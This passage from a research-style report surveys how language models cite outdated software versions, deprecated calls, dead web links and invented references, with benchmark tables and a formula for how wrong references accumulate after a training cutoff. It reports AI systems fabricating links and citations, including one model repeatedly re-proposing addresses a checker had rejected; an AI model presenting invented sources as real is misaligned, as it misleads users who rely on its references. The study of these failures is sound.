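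The warning did raise several models' pass rates, perhaps because it moved them to newer versions that would install. GPT-5.4 gained nothing in this respect even from the supplied versions, probably because most of its own choices already installed. (The last column of the table seems to cover 630 tasks rather than 724, so the gains are approximate.)

All ten models in the study came out before GPT-6 Astra. Newer models may choose better versions, but any model that relies on memory will miss flaws that people discover after its training cutoff.

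### Changes before and after the cutoff

PinTrace measures which versions models choose, while RustEvo² measures whether they can use functions that have changed. For RustEvo², Liang and colleagues collected 588 changes to Rust and 15 popular Rust packages, and had a language model write a programming task for each change, with tests to check the answer.

They then tested five models, with cutoffs between October 2023 and July 2024, on two groups of tasks. One group had 204 tasks based on changes from July to October 2023, and the other had 220 based on changes from September 2024 to January 2025. The models solved an average of 56.1% of the earlier tasks and 32.5% of the later ones. The models could still solve some of the later tasks partly because a function's name often indicates what it does.

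The difference of 23.6 points may not be entirely due to the training cutoff, because the later tasks may have been harder. When Liang and colleagues gave the five models, all of them now old, a description of the relevant function, the scores rose to 70.9% and 41.4%, and the difference grew to 29.5 points. If missing knowledge were the whole explanation, the descriptions should have narrowed the difference. Liang and colleagues suggest that models make better use of a description when they already know something about the function, which is also possible.

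Models make mistakes even with versions that they have seen in training. GitChameleon 2.0 has 328 problems about breaking changes in 26 Python packages, using versions released from 2014 to 2023, mostly before the models' cutoffs. Each prompt names the version, and Misra and colleagues run the answer on it. The largest models, including o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, solved between 48% and 51% of the problems. A later cutoff would not help much here, because the difficulty is in distinguishing several versions of the same package.

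The hardest kind of change differed between the two benchmarks. In GitChameleon 2.0, models did worst on newly added features and best on functions whose behaviour had changed. In RustEvo², they solved 65.8% of tasks on newly available functions but only 38.0% of those on changed behaviour. The difference may come from the prompts, because those in RustEvo² described each new function, whereas those in GitChameleon 2.0 left models to recall it, which is harder.

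Users can run an API call and see what happens, which they can't do with a web address or a paper. When Misra and colleagues ran the failed answers and showed the models the error messages, success rates rose by roughly 10 to 35 percentage points. GPT-4.1 mini's rate rose from 44.2% to 68.0%. This method works only when the mistake produces an error.

### Deprecated calls, then and now

The best-known figures on deprecated calls are now out of date. In a study of code completion, Chong Wang and others found that 25% to 38% of the relevant calls were deprecated, depending on the model. The study used 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python packages, so it measured how models behave where a deprecated option exists, not how often they use one in ordinary code. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites the study's figure of 37.4%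 for GPT-3.5.

Such a percentage also depends on which answers count. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, asked a model to complete the same piece of code five times. One answer used the deprecated `torch.norm`, one used its replacement, and three solved the problem with other functions. The deprecated share is 20% of all five answers but 50% of the two that used either the old function or its replacement. (Researchers can edit a model's weights to suppress deprecated calls, though Liu and colleagues found this harder for functions deprecated after the cutoff.)

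LibEvoBench is the closest comparison for 2026 models. Cipollone and colleagues tested 13 models without tools on PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The models had to fill in missing calls in real code, name a function from its description and recall its inputs. The table gives average scores for functions that stayed the same across the tracked versions and for functions that did not.

| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions |
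|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

Changes to functions therefore lower the better models' scores by about six or seven points, much less than the older percentages might suggest. Scores on changed functions were lowest for the newest versions of each package. Cipollone and colleagues report that closeness to the models' cutoffs does not explain this.

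The models hardly ever named a function that exists only in another version. They were more likely to pick the wrong function from the right version or to make one up. This suggests that the strongest models now make far fewer plainly outdated calls, although Chong Wang and others used a different measure. One reason is that the models fall back on familiar functions that work in most versions, which is safe but may miss a better new one.

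The models had more trouble with inputs. When they had to list all of a function's inputs for a given version, generally 6% to 14% of those they named belonged to a different version. Telling a model which version to write for did not improve its choice of function. Three of the models scored higher when allowed to reason at length before answering, but the gap between changed and unchanged functions still widened at the same rate from one PyTorch release to the next.

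## Dead and invented links in models' answers

Models get web links wrong as well as software calls. Rao and colleagues ran their two-step test on links from about a dozen AI systems with web search. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links did not open. 3% to 13% of the links also had no snapshot in the Wayback Machine, so these counted as invented instead of stale.

The links came from two sets of questions. One of them, DRBench, has 100 research questions in Chinese and English, and its makers had already collected answers from 23 systems, containing 53,090 links. Rao and colleagues analysed ten of the systems, which gave 23,269 links. They dropped the other 13 because the data were missing, too few or odd. For three of those 13, every link counted as invented, which they took as a sign that the system had not really searched the web.

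ExpertQA has 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. Rao and colleagues put its questions to three newer models with search switched on and collected 168,021 links.

These are the results for DRBench:

| System | Links | Dead | No snapshot (invented) | Snapshot (stale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
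| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini Search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o Search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Google's deep research agent is at the top of both ranges. For the other nine systems, 5.4% to 10.1% of the links were dead and 3.0% to 8.8% had no snapshot. The four GPT models gave only a few hundred links each, so their order in the table means little. For example, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.1's dead links runs from 3.0% to 7.7%.

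The share of dead links may be somewhat too high, because the program counted failed connections as dead. When Rao and colleagues opened 65 such addresses from ExpertQA in an automated browser, about half led to a site that was still running.

### Why some systems have no stale links

About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had an archived snapshot. Rao and colleagues think the agent did search the web, but through an index that still listed pages no longer online. Some pages may also have disappeared after the agent cited them, since DRBench dates from June 2025 and the study from 2026.

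The four GPT models with ordinary search produced roughly 109 dead links in total, and none of those links had a snapshot. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models wrote addresses without taking them from search results, but they could not look inside the systems to check.

That would explain the invented links, but the complete lack of stale ones is odd, because a model that recalls addresses from its training should sometimes recall a real page that has since disappeared. The way these models write addresses may have stopped the archive from finding a match. For instance, an address with extra tracking text at the end would usually have no snapshot of its own. Rao and colleagues report no such problem.

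### Deep research agents and ordinary search

A deep research agent runs many searches, reads what it finds and writes a long report. In DRBench, Google's agent gave 113.1 links per question and OpenAI's gave 41.2, compared with 3.0 to 24.3 for models that did a single round of search.

Rao and colleagues found that 10.7% of the two agents' pooled links were invented, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary search models. Dead links made up 16.2% of the agents' links and 6.8% of the search models'. The researchers suggest that an agent may combine the addresses of several pages it has read into a plausible new one.

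However, Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links, so the pooled figures mostly describe that one product. OpenAI's agent invented links at a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary search models. Rao and colleagues think it may cite only pages it has visited. Because the two agents differ so much, the study cannot show that deep research in general leads to more invented links.

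On ExpertQA, models that gave more links per question did not have a smaller share of dead ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 10.7 links per question, of which 4.2% were dead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 28.3, with 9.4% dead, and GPT-5.1 gave 46.4, with 8.5% dead.

### Differences between fields

In the ExpertQA results, the share of dead links also varied by subject. Across the three models, it ran from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share varied most, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine.

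Rao and colleagues suggest that medical pages move or disappear as clinical guidelines change. That can explain only part of the dead links, because the rates differed between models on the same medical questions, at 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini. The pages each search tool selects seem to matter at least as much as the field.

Many of the ExpertQA links may never have appeared in an answer, because Rao and colleagues took them from the source lists that the companies' search tools return. They took the DRBench links from the text of the answers. The ExpertQA rates therefore partly measure how many dead pages the search indexes contain.

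GPT-5.1's share of dead links also depends heavily on how Rao and colleagues counted links to Reddit, which made up 18.2% of the model's links. Reddit blocks programs that request many pages quickly. Rao and colleagues opened some of the Reddit links by hand and then counted them all as live, which gave a dead share of 8.5%. The share would be 10.4% without the Reddit links and 26.7% if all of them were dead.

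### How many "invented" links were real pages

Gaps in the archive make the rates of invented links too high. Rao and colleagues acknowledge the gaps but still describe their rates as lower bounds.

The size of the error depends on how many dead pages the archive holds. The Internet Archive looked up the addresses from Pew's study and found that 26% were dead, including 16% that had a snapshot, so it held about 62% of the dead pages. For links from *New York Times* articles it held 95%, though that sample came from articles already in the archive.

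Let D be the share of a system's links that are dead, S the share that are dead and have a snapshot, and c the share of real dead pages that the archive holds. The real pages among the dead links then make up S / c, and the rest are invented:

invented = D − S / c

For OpenAI's deep research agent, S is 6.6%. With c at 62%, S / c is 10.7%, slightly more than the 10.1% of its links that were dead, so all of the dead links could have pointed to pages that once existed.

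The table applies the formula to both deep research agents. Rao and colleagues did not make this correction. The last two columns combine their rates with the Internet Archive's coverage figures.

| Agent | Dead | With a snapshot | Invented, as published | Invented, if the archive holds 95% | Invented, if it holds 62% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 0% |
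| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% | 13.0% | About 10% |

If the archive held 62% of dead pages, the rate of invented links would also fall to almost zero for both Claude models. The published data therefore cannot show whether these three systems invent about 3% of their links or hardly any. Google's agent clearly does invent links, because nearly 8% of its links would be invented even if the archive held only 48% of dead pages, as it did for Pew's general sample of the web. The correction leaves the four GPT models' rates unchanged, because none of their dead links had a snapshot.

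There is direct evidence that the test mislabels some real pages as invented. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sorted the links in real chats into the same categories. Some of the links classified as invented had appeared in the model's search results. Search engines normally list pages that their crawlers have fetched, so most of these pages had probably existed.

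The archive's coverage of the pages AI models cite is unknown. Amani and colleagues found that models tend to cite popular sites, which the archive probably covers better than it covers Pew's random pages, so the real rates are likely to lie between those in the last two columns.

### Newer systems and everyday questions

Rao and colleagues tested only models released in 2025 or earlier. Amani and colleagues analyzed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent 1,000 of the users' prompts to newer models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In both parts of the study, only 1% to 2% of the links counted as invented.

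Better models may explain some of the difference from DRBench's range of 3% to 13%. The questions were also easier to find sources for, since ordinary users ask about travel and health more often than for research reports.

Nearly all the links in the donated chats came from search results. About 5% of the links that ChatGPT and Claude cited did not come from search, compared with less than 1% of Grok's and none of DeepSeek's.

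Comparing models with ordinary web search helps show how many dead links come from the index and how many from the model. Law (2025), in *New Study*, used data from the marketing company Ahrefs to find the share of cited addresses that returned a 404 error. The share was 2.38% for ChatGPT, 0.87% for Perplexity, 0.86% for Gemini and 0.54% for Microsoft Copilot, compared with 0.84% among the top 20 Google results for 400,000 searches.

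Perplexity and Gemini gave about as many dead links as Google, and only ChatGPT gave clearly more. Law could check only addresses in Ahrefs' database, which left out 38% of ChatGPT's. Invented addresses are less likely than real ones to be in it, so the true gap is probably wider.

Newer research agents also do better than those in DRBench. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 130 research questions to 14 models working as web-search agents. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94% to 100% of the links opened, even with blocked pages counted as failures. The researchers seem to have tested the links soon after the agents wrote them, so there was little time for link rot, whereas Rao and colleagues tested older answers.

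### Models that answer from memory

Models that can search do not always do so. Amani and colleagues found that, for the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3 searched 140 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 825 times. When a model answers from memory, far more of the links and papers it gives are wrong.

Wu and others built SourceCheckup in 2025 to check the sources that models give for medical answers. According to Rao and colleagues, only 40% to 70% of the links that models gave without web access were valid. Wu's team also looked up the invalid links in the Wayback Machine and found snapshots for few of them, so most were probably invented rather than links to pages that had disappeared. They concluded that invented links were not a problem for models with web access, but the DRBench results contradict this.

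Models recall papers no better than links. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, 10 to 30 at a time. A program searched for each title in two academic databases and then on the web, and accepted the reference if it found a title at least 90% similar. It found no match for 50.3% of the 331,809 references it could read. The researchers checked 400 of these by hand, and the program was right about 392.

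The share of invented references varied enormously:

| Model | Invented references |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 94.9% |

These rates are probably higher than a normal user would see. The prompt required an exact number of references and did not allow an empty list, so a model that was asked for ten papers and could recall only four had to make up the other six. Xu and colleagues call their figures a controlled baseline for this reason.

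Xu and colleagues also ran every request with online search and step-by-step reasoning switched on. The average rate rose slightly, from 52.7% to 54.8%, while GPT-5's rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. These results are weak evidence about search in commercial products, because the researchers used a third-party service whose settings may not have activated the companies' own search tools.

References with recent dates were much more likely to be invented. The models invented 27.6% of the references they dated to 2000 and 98.8% of those they dated to 2025. They came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so they could have learned of few papers from 2025.

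Models also invent more references on obscure subjects. In Xu and colleagues' test, the average rate ranged from 28.8% in computational linguistics to 80.2% in digital libraries. Rao and colleagues' review describes a mental health study by Linardon and others, in which a model made up 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on two less-studied disorders. The real papers that models cite are mostly famous ones. In another study from the same review, about 90% of the real papers that GPT-4o named were among the most-cited 10% in their field.

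Models also repeat these famous papers. When Xu and colleagues sent the same request several times, the real references came up again much more often than the invented ones. A model may therefore invent few references because it keeps naming the same few well-known papers, which may not help someone who needs a source for a particular claim.

Some untraceable references end up in published work, where later models can learn them. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. On average, 0.89% of the papers from 2020 to 2024 had at least one reference that was untraceable or had seriously wrong details, and the share rose to 1.61% in 2025. AI writing tools may explain the rise, though people made such mistakes before ChatGPT. Sixteen papers cited a real paper on image recognition under the same wrong title. The error probably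 came from the citation button on the website that hosts the paper.

### Letting a model check its own links

Asking a model whether a reference is real does not work well. Xu and colleagues gave the 13 models 100 references, half of them real. On average, the models judged 38% correctly, which is worse than guessing.

Rao and colleagues instead gave models a tool called urlhealth, which runs a simpler version of their two-step test in 83 lines of Python. It looks for a snapshot only when the server returns 404, and it labels any other error or failed connection as unknown.

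Three models answered 435 of the ExpertQA questions and could call the link-checking tool any number of times before finishing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could search and check links in the same turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its answer first and checked the links in a second turn, because Google's interface did not allow searching and link checking in the same turn.

| Model | Broken links before | Broken links after | Could not be classified |
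|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but its size is uncertain. A table of outcomes in the same paper puts the share of broken links after checking at 2.4% for GPT-5.1, 0.7% for Gemini and 0.5% for Claude. The table may include links that the models proposed and later dropped, though that would not explain why Claude's figure is lower there. GPT-5.1's share before checking is also puzzling, because it is nearly twice the 8.5% that Rao and colleagues found on the full set of questions, even though urlhealth counts fewer kinds of failure as broken than the main test did.

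The last column also includes some failures. Rao and colleagues opened 600 unclassified links from the original ExpertQA results in an automated browser. About 89% were live or led to a working site that blocked access, and 11% were dead. If the same is true of the links that remained after checking, each model's failure rate after checking would rise by 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points, to roughly 1.5% to 3%. That is still low, but higher than the under 1% that Rao and colleagues report.

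A link checker helps only if the model acts on its results. In an early trial, the small model GPT-5 nano used the same checker, but 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still broken. It kept proposing addresses the checker had already rejected, and 48 invented links remained after as many as 14 rounds of checking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically took four rounds, mostly because it had more links to test.

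Checking that a link opens doesn't show that the page supports the claim. When Onweller and colleagues had a language model compare claims with the pages cited for them, only 39% to 77% of the claims from the 11 commercial models passed, depending on the model, although nearly all the links worked. When the researchers raised the limit on an agent's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of the links still worked throughout that range.

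Some claims may have failed because of the method. Onweller and colleagues applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including any that the agent may not have been citing it for.

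## Estimating how many references are wrong as time passes

A model's reference may be an invented link, a dead link or a link to a page that has changed. Each failure has a measured rate, and one formula can combine these rates into the share of references that are wrong at a given time after the training cutoff. The formula is for a model that answers without search.

### The formula

wrong share = 1 − (1 − f) × Σ w(a) × S(a + t) × C(a + t)

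- t is the number of years since the cutoff.
- f is the invented share, meaning the fraction of references that never existed.
- w(a) is the fraction of the real references that the training data last recorded a years before the cutoff. The fractions for all values of a add up to 1.
- S is the survival curve. S(a + t) is the fraction of pages that still open a + t years after a crawler recorded them.
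- C is the fraction of those surviving pages whose content still holds. Loss of content is the problem that *SemLink* (2026) calls semantic drift.

A reference is right only if the page existed, still opens and still contains the information. The fraction that passes each test is measured among the references that passed the previous one, so we multiply the fractions. The sum Σ averages over references of different ages, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the share of references that are wrong.

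The formula evaluates S at a + t because a page can disappear at any time after a crawler records it, including before the cutoff. If a model has a January 2026 cutoff and a crawler last saw a page in July 2024, then by January 2027, one year after the cutoff, the page has had two and a half years to disappear. Counting only from the cutoff would mean assuming that every page was still available on that date.

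### A worked example with Pew's curve

In the Pew figures from Chapekis and colleagues, where time is also measured from the date of a crawl, S is 0.92 after half a year, 0.85 after one and a half years, 0.78 after two and a half and 0.73 after three and a half.

Suppose that the training data last recorded half of a model's real references half a year before the cutoff and the other half one and a half years before it. Suppose also that no surviving page has changed, so C = 1. On the cutoff day, the fraction of real references that still open is

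0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.885

so about 12% are already dead. A year later the two halves are one and a half and two and a half years old, and 19% are dead. After two years it is 25%.

If the model also invents 10% of its references, the wrong share on the cutoff day is

1 − 0.9 × 0.885 ≈ 0.20

In this example, the share of wrong references rises to 27% one year after the cutoff and 32% after two. Users never get a model on its cutoff day, though. GPT-5.4 came out about seven months after its cutoff, and the share is already about 24% after half a year.

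### What to use for the invented share

The 10% above is a round number. Measurements of how much models invent from memory vary so widely that the choice of f affects the estimate more than any other term in the formula.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked models without web access to supply it. They searched four databases for every title the models returned. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that did not exist. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

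Refusals complicate the comparison between models. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all its responses, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. The 21.3% is the right figure for the formula because a refusal contains no reference that could be wrong. The 35.3% also counts refusals in its total, so the share among references given is probably higher.

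The test concerned papers. The nearest equivalent for web addresses is in *Octen-WebGR* (2026), where six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote ten addresses from memory for each of 5,000 search queries. Depending on the model, 38% to 61% of the addresses were among 349 million that users had clicked. At most the other 39% to 62% were invented or dead, and the true share is probably well below that, because a real page that nobody clicked counts against the model. The prompt also required exactly ten addresses per query, although most of the queries were searches for one particular site, so the models had to guess.

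An f of 35% is therefore a reasonable high value for current models, though some do much worse. Xu and colleagues found 94.9% for one model they tested. With an f that high, two more years add less than one percentage point to the share of wrong references, because hardly any real references are left to go out of date.

Published papers rarely vanish, so for papers S stays close to 1 and the wrong share stays close to f over time, apart from retractions. The wrong share depends more on what counts as wrong. Topaz and colleagues found that when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it listed the authors correctly only 51.7% of the time. In the other cases, it usually got the first author right and made up the rest. If any mistake in the author list makes a reference wrong, 68% of the responses from the 2026 models were wrong or missing.

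### Adding pages that have changed

Zhang's recheck of cited sources and the Harvard team's check of *New York Times* links imply that 2% to 2.6% of surviving pages lose the cited information each year. The lower half of the table uses 2.5%, so C(x) = 0.975ˣ for a page x years after a crawler recorded it.

| Invented share f | Content drift | At the cutoff | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
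|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 12% | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| 10% | None | 20% | 27% | 32% | 37% |
| 35% | None | 42% | 47% | 51% | 54% |
| 0% | 2.5% a year | 14% | 22% | 30% | 36% |
| 10% | 2.5% a year | 22% | 30% | 37% | 43% |
| 35% | 2.5% a year | 44% | 50% | 54% | 59% |

Drift adds about two percentage points to the share of wrong references at the start and five or six after three years. The drift rate comes from news articles and from AI answers written with retrieval, so it may not fit the pages that a model cites without retrieval.

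A strict definition of drift, which counts any change in a page's text, would give a much higher estimate. Jones and colleagues found that the text of about 70% of surviving pages had changed in some way after three years. With C at 0.3 and f at 10%, about 80% of references would be wrong two years after the cutoff. Few users would call a reference wrong because the page has a new menu, so the lenient rate seems better.

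### The same estimate for software versions

The survival curve does not apply to version numbers, because they have no page that can disappear. The corresponding measure is the version lag that Wang and colleagues found. If the median recommended version was released L months before the cutoff, then t months after the cutoff it is L + t months old.

| Model | Median age at the cutoff | After 1 year | After 2 years | When half of the versions are over two years old |
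|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 9 months | 21 months | 33 months | 15 months after the cutoff |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 months | 28 months | 40 months | 8 months after the cutoff |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 31 months | 43 months | 55 months | 7 months before the cutoff |

(Only GPT-5.4's cutoff comes from its developer.)

The two-year limit in the last column is arbitrary, but with it the median can be turned into a wrong share. GPT-5.4 reached the limit in April 2026, a month after its release. When it had to write versions beside its imports, 8.7% of its package references matched no published release. The share that was either invented or more than two years old was then

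1 − 0.913 × 0.5 ≈ 0.54

An old version can still work, however. GPT-5.4's code passed 48.6% of the tests with the versions it chose, and 47.9% when it mostly left the version out and got the latest release, so its older choices did not lower its pass rate.

Wang and colleagues ran the tests on Python 3.12, which was released in October 2023. The four other models with a known median mostly chose versions older than that release, and most of their code failed. Software references seem to fail many at once, when users move to a new environment, and an estimate based on age alone will miss that.

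Known security flaws build up more steadily. Of the distinct flaws in the versions that Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended, 72.3% were public before its January 2025 cutoff, and the other 27.7% were disclosed over roughly the next 13 months. The number of known flaws in the same versions thus grew by about 38% in that time. Some of that growth may come from packages for which the model gave no version and the researchers filled in a recent one.

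### Most of the error is there from the start

With f at 10% and no drift, 20% of references are wrong on the cutoff day and 32% are wrong two years later. With f at 35%, the figures are 42% and 51%. Ageing adds about six points a year in the first case and four in the second. The yearly increase is smaller for a model that invents more references because it has fewer correct ones that can go out of date.

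How much a newer model helps therefore depends on f. When f is 10%, 27% of a model's references are wrong one year after its cutoff. Replacing it with a model whose cutoff is a year later would reduce that share to 20%, and stopping the old model from inventing references would reduce it to 19%. When f is 35%, the later cutoff would reduce the share from 47% to 42%, while stopping the old model from inventing references would again reduce it to 19%.

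Newer models may not invent fewer references, either. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared models from 2025 and 2026 on mathematics problems without internet access. In all four pairs, the newer model gave more fake citations per response, several times as many in three of them, mainly because it cited much more. The share of citations that were fake did not always rise. One conjecture in the paper is that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing sources, so the models keep citing when the tools are missing. If that is right, progress on search could make answers from memory worse.

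### Testing the assumptions

The next table changes the example's assumptions one at a time. Every row starts from an f of 10% and no drift.

| Change to the example | At the cutoff | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 27% | 32% |
| The model's knowledge is a year older than its stated cutoff | 27% | 32% | 37% |
| References spread evenly over the five years before the cutoff | 29% | 33% | 35% |
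| Pages disappear half as often as Pew's | 15% | 18% | 21% |
| Pages have a half-life of three and a half years | 26% | 39% | 50% |
| Soft 404s count as dead | 24% | 33% | 40% |
| Each year, 5% more questions concern subjects newer than the cutoff | 20% | 30% | 39% |

Nobody has published the mix of reference ages, w(a), for any model, so the even split between two ages is a guess. Tests of what models know suggest that the references may be older than this split assumes. For Cohere's Command A, which has a stated cutoff of July 2024, Pęzik and colleagues measured drops in knowledge in February 2023 and April 2024. For Claude 3 Haiku, they measured one drop, seven months before the stated cutoff. If the whole mix is a year older, the wrong share on the cutoff day equals the original estimate for a year later, and every figure moves one column to the left.

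Spreading the references over five years has a different effect. More of them are wrong at the start, but the share then grows slowly, since old pages that have survived this long tend to last. (Part of the slowdown comes from Pew's pages from 2017, which did oddly well.)

A dead address can also look new in the training data, because a crawler may record a live page whose links are dead. In the Pew study, 11% of the reference links on English Wikipedia no longer worked, so a model that learned its addresses from Wikipedia's reference lists would start close to the example's 12% even if the crawl were recent.

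Models mostly recall addresses that appear often in their training text, and those pages probably last longer than the ones Pew sampled at random from a crawl. The best evidence comes from Zhang, who found that 11.8% of the pages AI systems cited in 2023 were dead three years later, judged by status code, whereas Pew's curve would give about a quarter. Those systems could look things up, so their sources may differ from what a model remembers, but this result is why the table includes a row in which pages disappear half as often.

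Popularity may not protect links in general. Chapekis and colleagues found at least one broken link on 25% of pages from the most visited fifth of news sites and on 26% from the least visited fifth. However, this compares the sites that contain the links and shows little about the pages they link to.

The half-life of three and a half years is a rough figure for the Old Dominion sample, and it is probably too pessimistic for the pages a model cites. The soft 404 row raises Pew's losses by 36% because Zhang's count grew by that proportion when soft 404s were added.

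The formula holds f constant, but in new answers f should rise as users ask about things that happened after the cutoff. The last row assumes the model invents every reference on such subjects, which is close to what Xu and colleagues found for references dated 2025. The 5% a year is only illustrative, but it adds seven percentage points in two years, more than drift does.

Rao and colleagues found that, with search switched on, 8.2% of links were dead overall and the rate varied by field. If dead links in answers from memory varied between fields in the same proportion, the example's 27% after one year would be about 21% in business and 33% in theology.

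Links can die in groups when a whole site closes. This doesn't change the average share of dead links, but it makes the number in any single answer much less predictable. At Pew's overall loss of 25%, five links to five unrelated sites would all be dead in about one answer in a thousand (0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001). Five links to the same site would all be dead at least 9% of the time, which is the share of Pew's pages on dead domains. Models that repeatedly cite the same site run this risk.

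### Comparison with measured failure rates

In real chats, links from memory have failed much less often than the formula predicts. Amani and colleagues found 8,930 links in the donated ChatGPT conversations that did not come from search results. Of these, 0.97% counted as invented and 0.76% as dead, lower rates than among the links ChatGPT took from search. Of Claude's 259 links from memory, 3.1% counted as invented and 6.6% as dead.

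The links ChatGPT gave from memory were overwhelmingly to Wikipedia, where articles rarely disappear, while Claude's were spread over many sites, including those of Salesforce and Asus. This difference supports the idea that a model's dead links depend on how famous the pages it usually cites are, though Claude's figure is based on only 17 dead links.

Part of the gap arises because Amani and colleagues counted a link as dead only if it returned a 404 or 410 error. They put failed connections, including those to domains that no longer exist, among the 9% to 11% of links they could not classify. Leaving dead domains out of Pew's losses would lower the prediction for one year after the cutoff from 19% to about 12%, which is still almost twice Claude's figure. The models also had search available in these chats and may have given an address from memory only when they were highly confident in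 it, so the chats don't test models that have to answer from memory.

Wu and others did run that test for SourceCheckup. The models in the first version of their paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), were GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Mistral Medium and Gemini Pro. The formula can be turned round to find the invented share that would produce their 40% to 70% of valid addresses:

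f = 1 − (valid share) / Σ w(a) S(a + t)

If the models were a year past their cutoffs, the sum is 0.815 and f is between 14% and 51%. The 35% in the worked table is near the middle of that range. At the lower end, about half of the invalid links should have been real pages that had gone offline, but Wu's team found archived copies of few of them. Either the archive had missed many pages or, again, the real pages that models cite stay online longer than Pew's.

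The results for GPT-4o Search, which Rao and colleagues suspected of writing addresses from memory, raise the same doubt. Its training data ended in October 2023, so by Pew's curve about 22% of its links should have been stale by 2026, but none of the 387 were. The formula therefore probably overestimates dead links for the pages that models tend to cite, and the row with half of Pew's losses looks more realistic than the original example. For a model that invents 35% of its references, using that row gives 39% wrong at the cutoff and 43% two years later.

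### The missing experiment

All of these comparisons use a single check of each link, and most mix models with different cutoffs. To measure ageing directly, researchers would need to ask one frozen model the same questions every six months and test every reference it gives.

The model would have to be one that anyone can download, because companies often shut down hosted models within a year. With the same weights and settings, and with search off, any change in the share of wrong references beyond random variation between answers would come from changes to the web. The researchers should also recheck the links from the first set of answers each time, which removes the random variation.

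On the first day, the researchers would save a copy of every page that opened, so that later rounds could distinguish dead pages from changed ones without relying on a web archive. A model with public training data, such as OLMo 2, would be the best choice because they could look up each address in the data to see whether it was ever there and when a crawler last recorded it. They could then measure both f and w(a) instead of guessing them. A second set of questions, with new ones about recent events added each round, would show how quickly f rises.

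The experiment would not have to be large. Under the assumptions of the first example, the share of references that are wrong at the five checks over two years would be about 20%, 24%, 27%, 29% and 32%. Among 5,000 links, that means roughly 150 new failures in the first six months, enough to distinguish from chance unless most of them were on a few sites. If only half as many failed, it would probably be because famous pages last longer. If the first set of links hardly changed while answers to the new questions got steadily worse, the main effect of age would be more invented references, and a later cutoff would help more than the formula suggests.

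## Supplying current documents or editing the model's memory

Correcting an old reference doesn't require a newer model. Software can fetch the current page and put it in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Someone with access to the weights can also edit them so that the old reference comes up less often. Fetching documents corrects more references, and sooner, but models often fail to follow the page they are given, and the page may itself be old.

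### When the page and the weights disagree

When a model answers with a page in its prompt, both the page and the model's weights affect the probability of every next token. No separate step compares the two and picks the newer one. If the page gives a new function name, that name becomes more likely, but the many old examples in the training text still raise the probability of the old name.

Ashik and colleagues tested this clash with 270 changes, all released after December 2023, from the release notes of Python packages such as NumPy, SciPy and pandas. They covered 45 functions that maintainers had deprecated or removed in favour of another, 128 whose name, inputs or output had changed, and 97 new functions. The 11 models dated from 2023 or had cutoffs in that year, so they could hardly have learned of the changes in training. Ten were open models with 1.3 billion to 34 billion weights,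 and one was GPT-4o mini.

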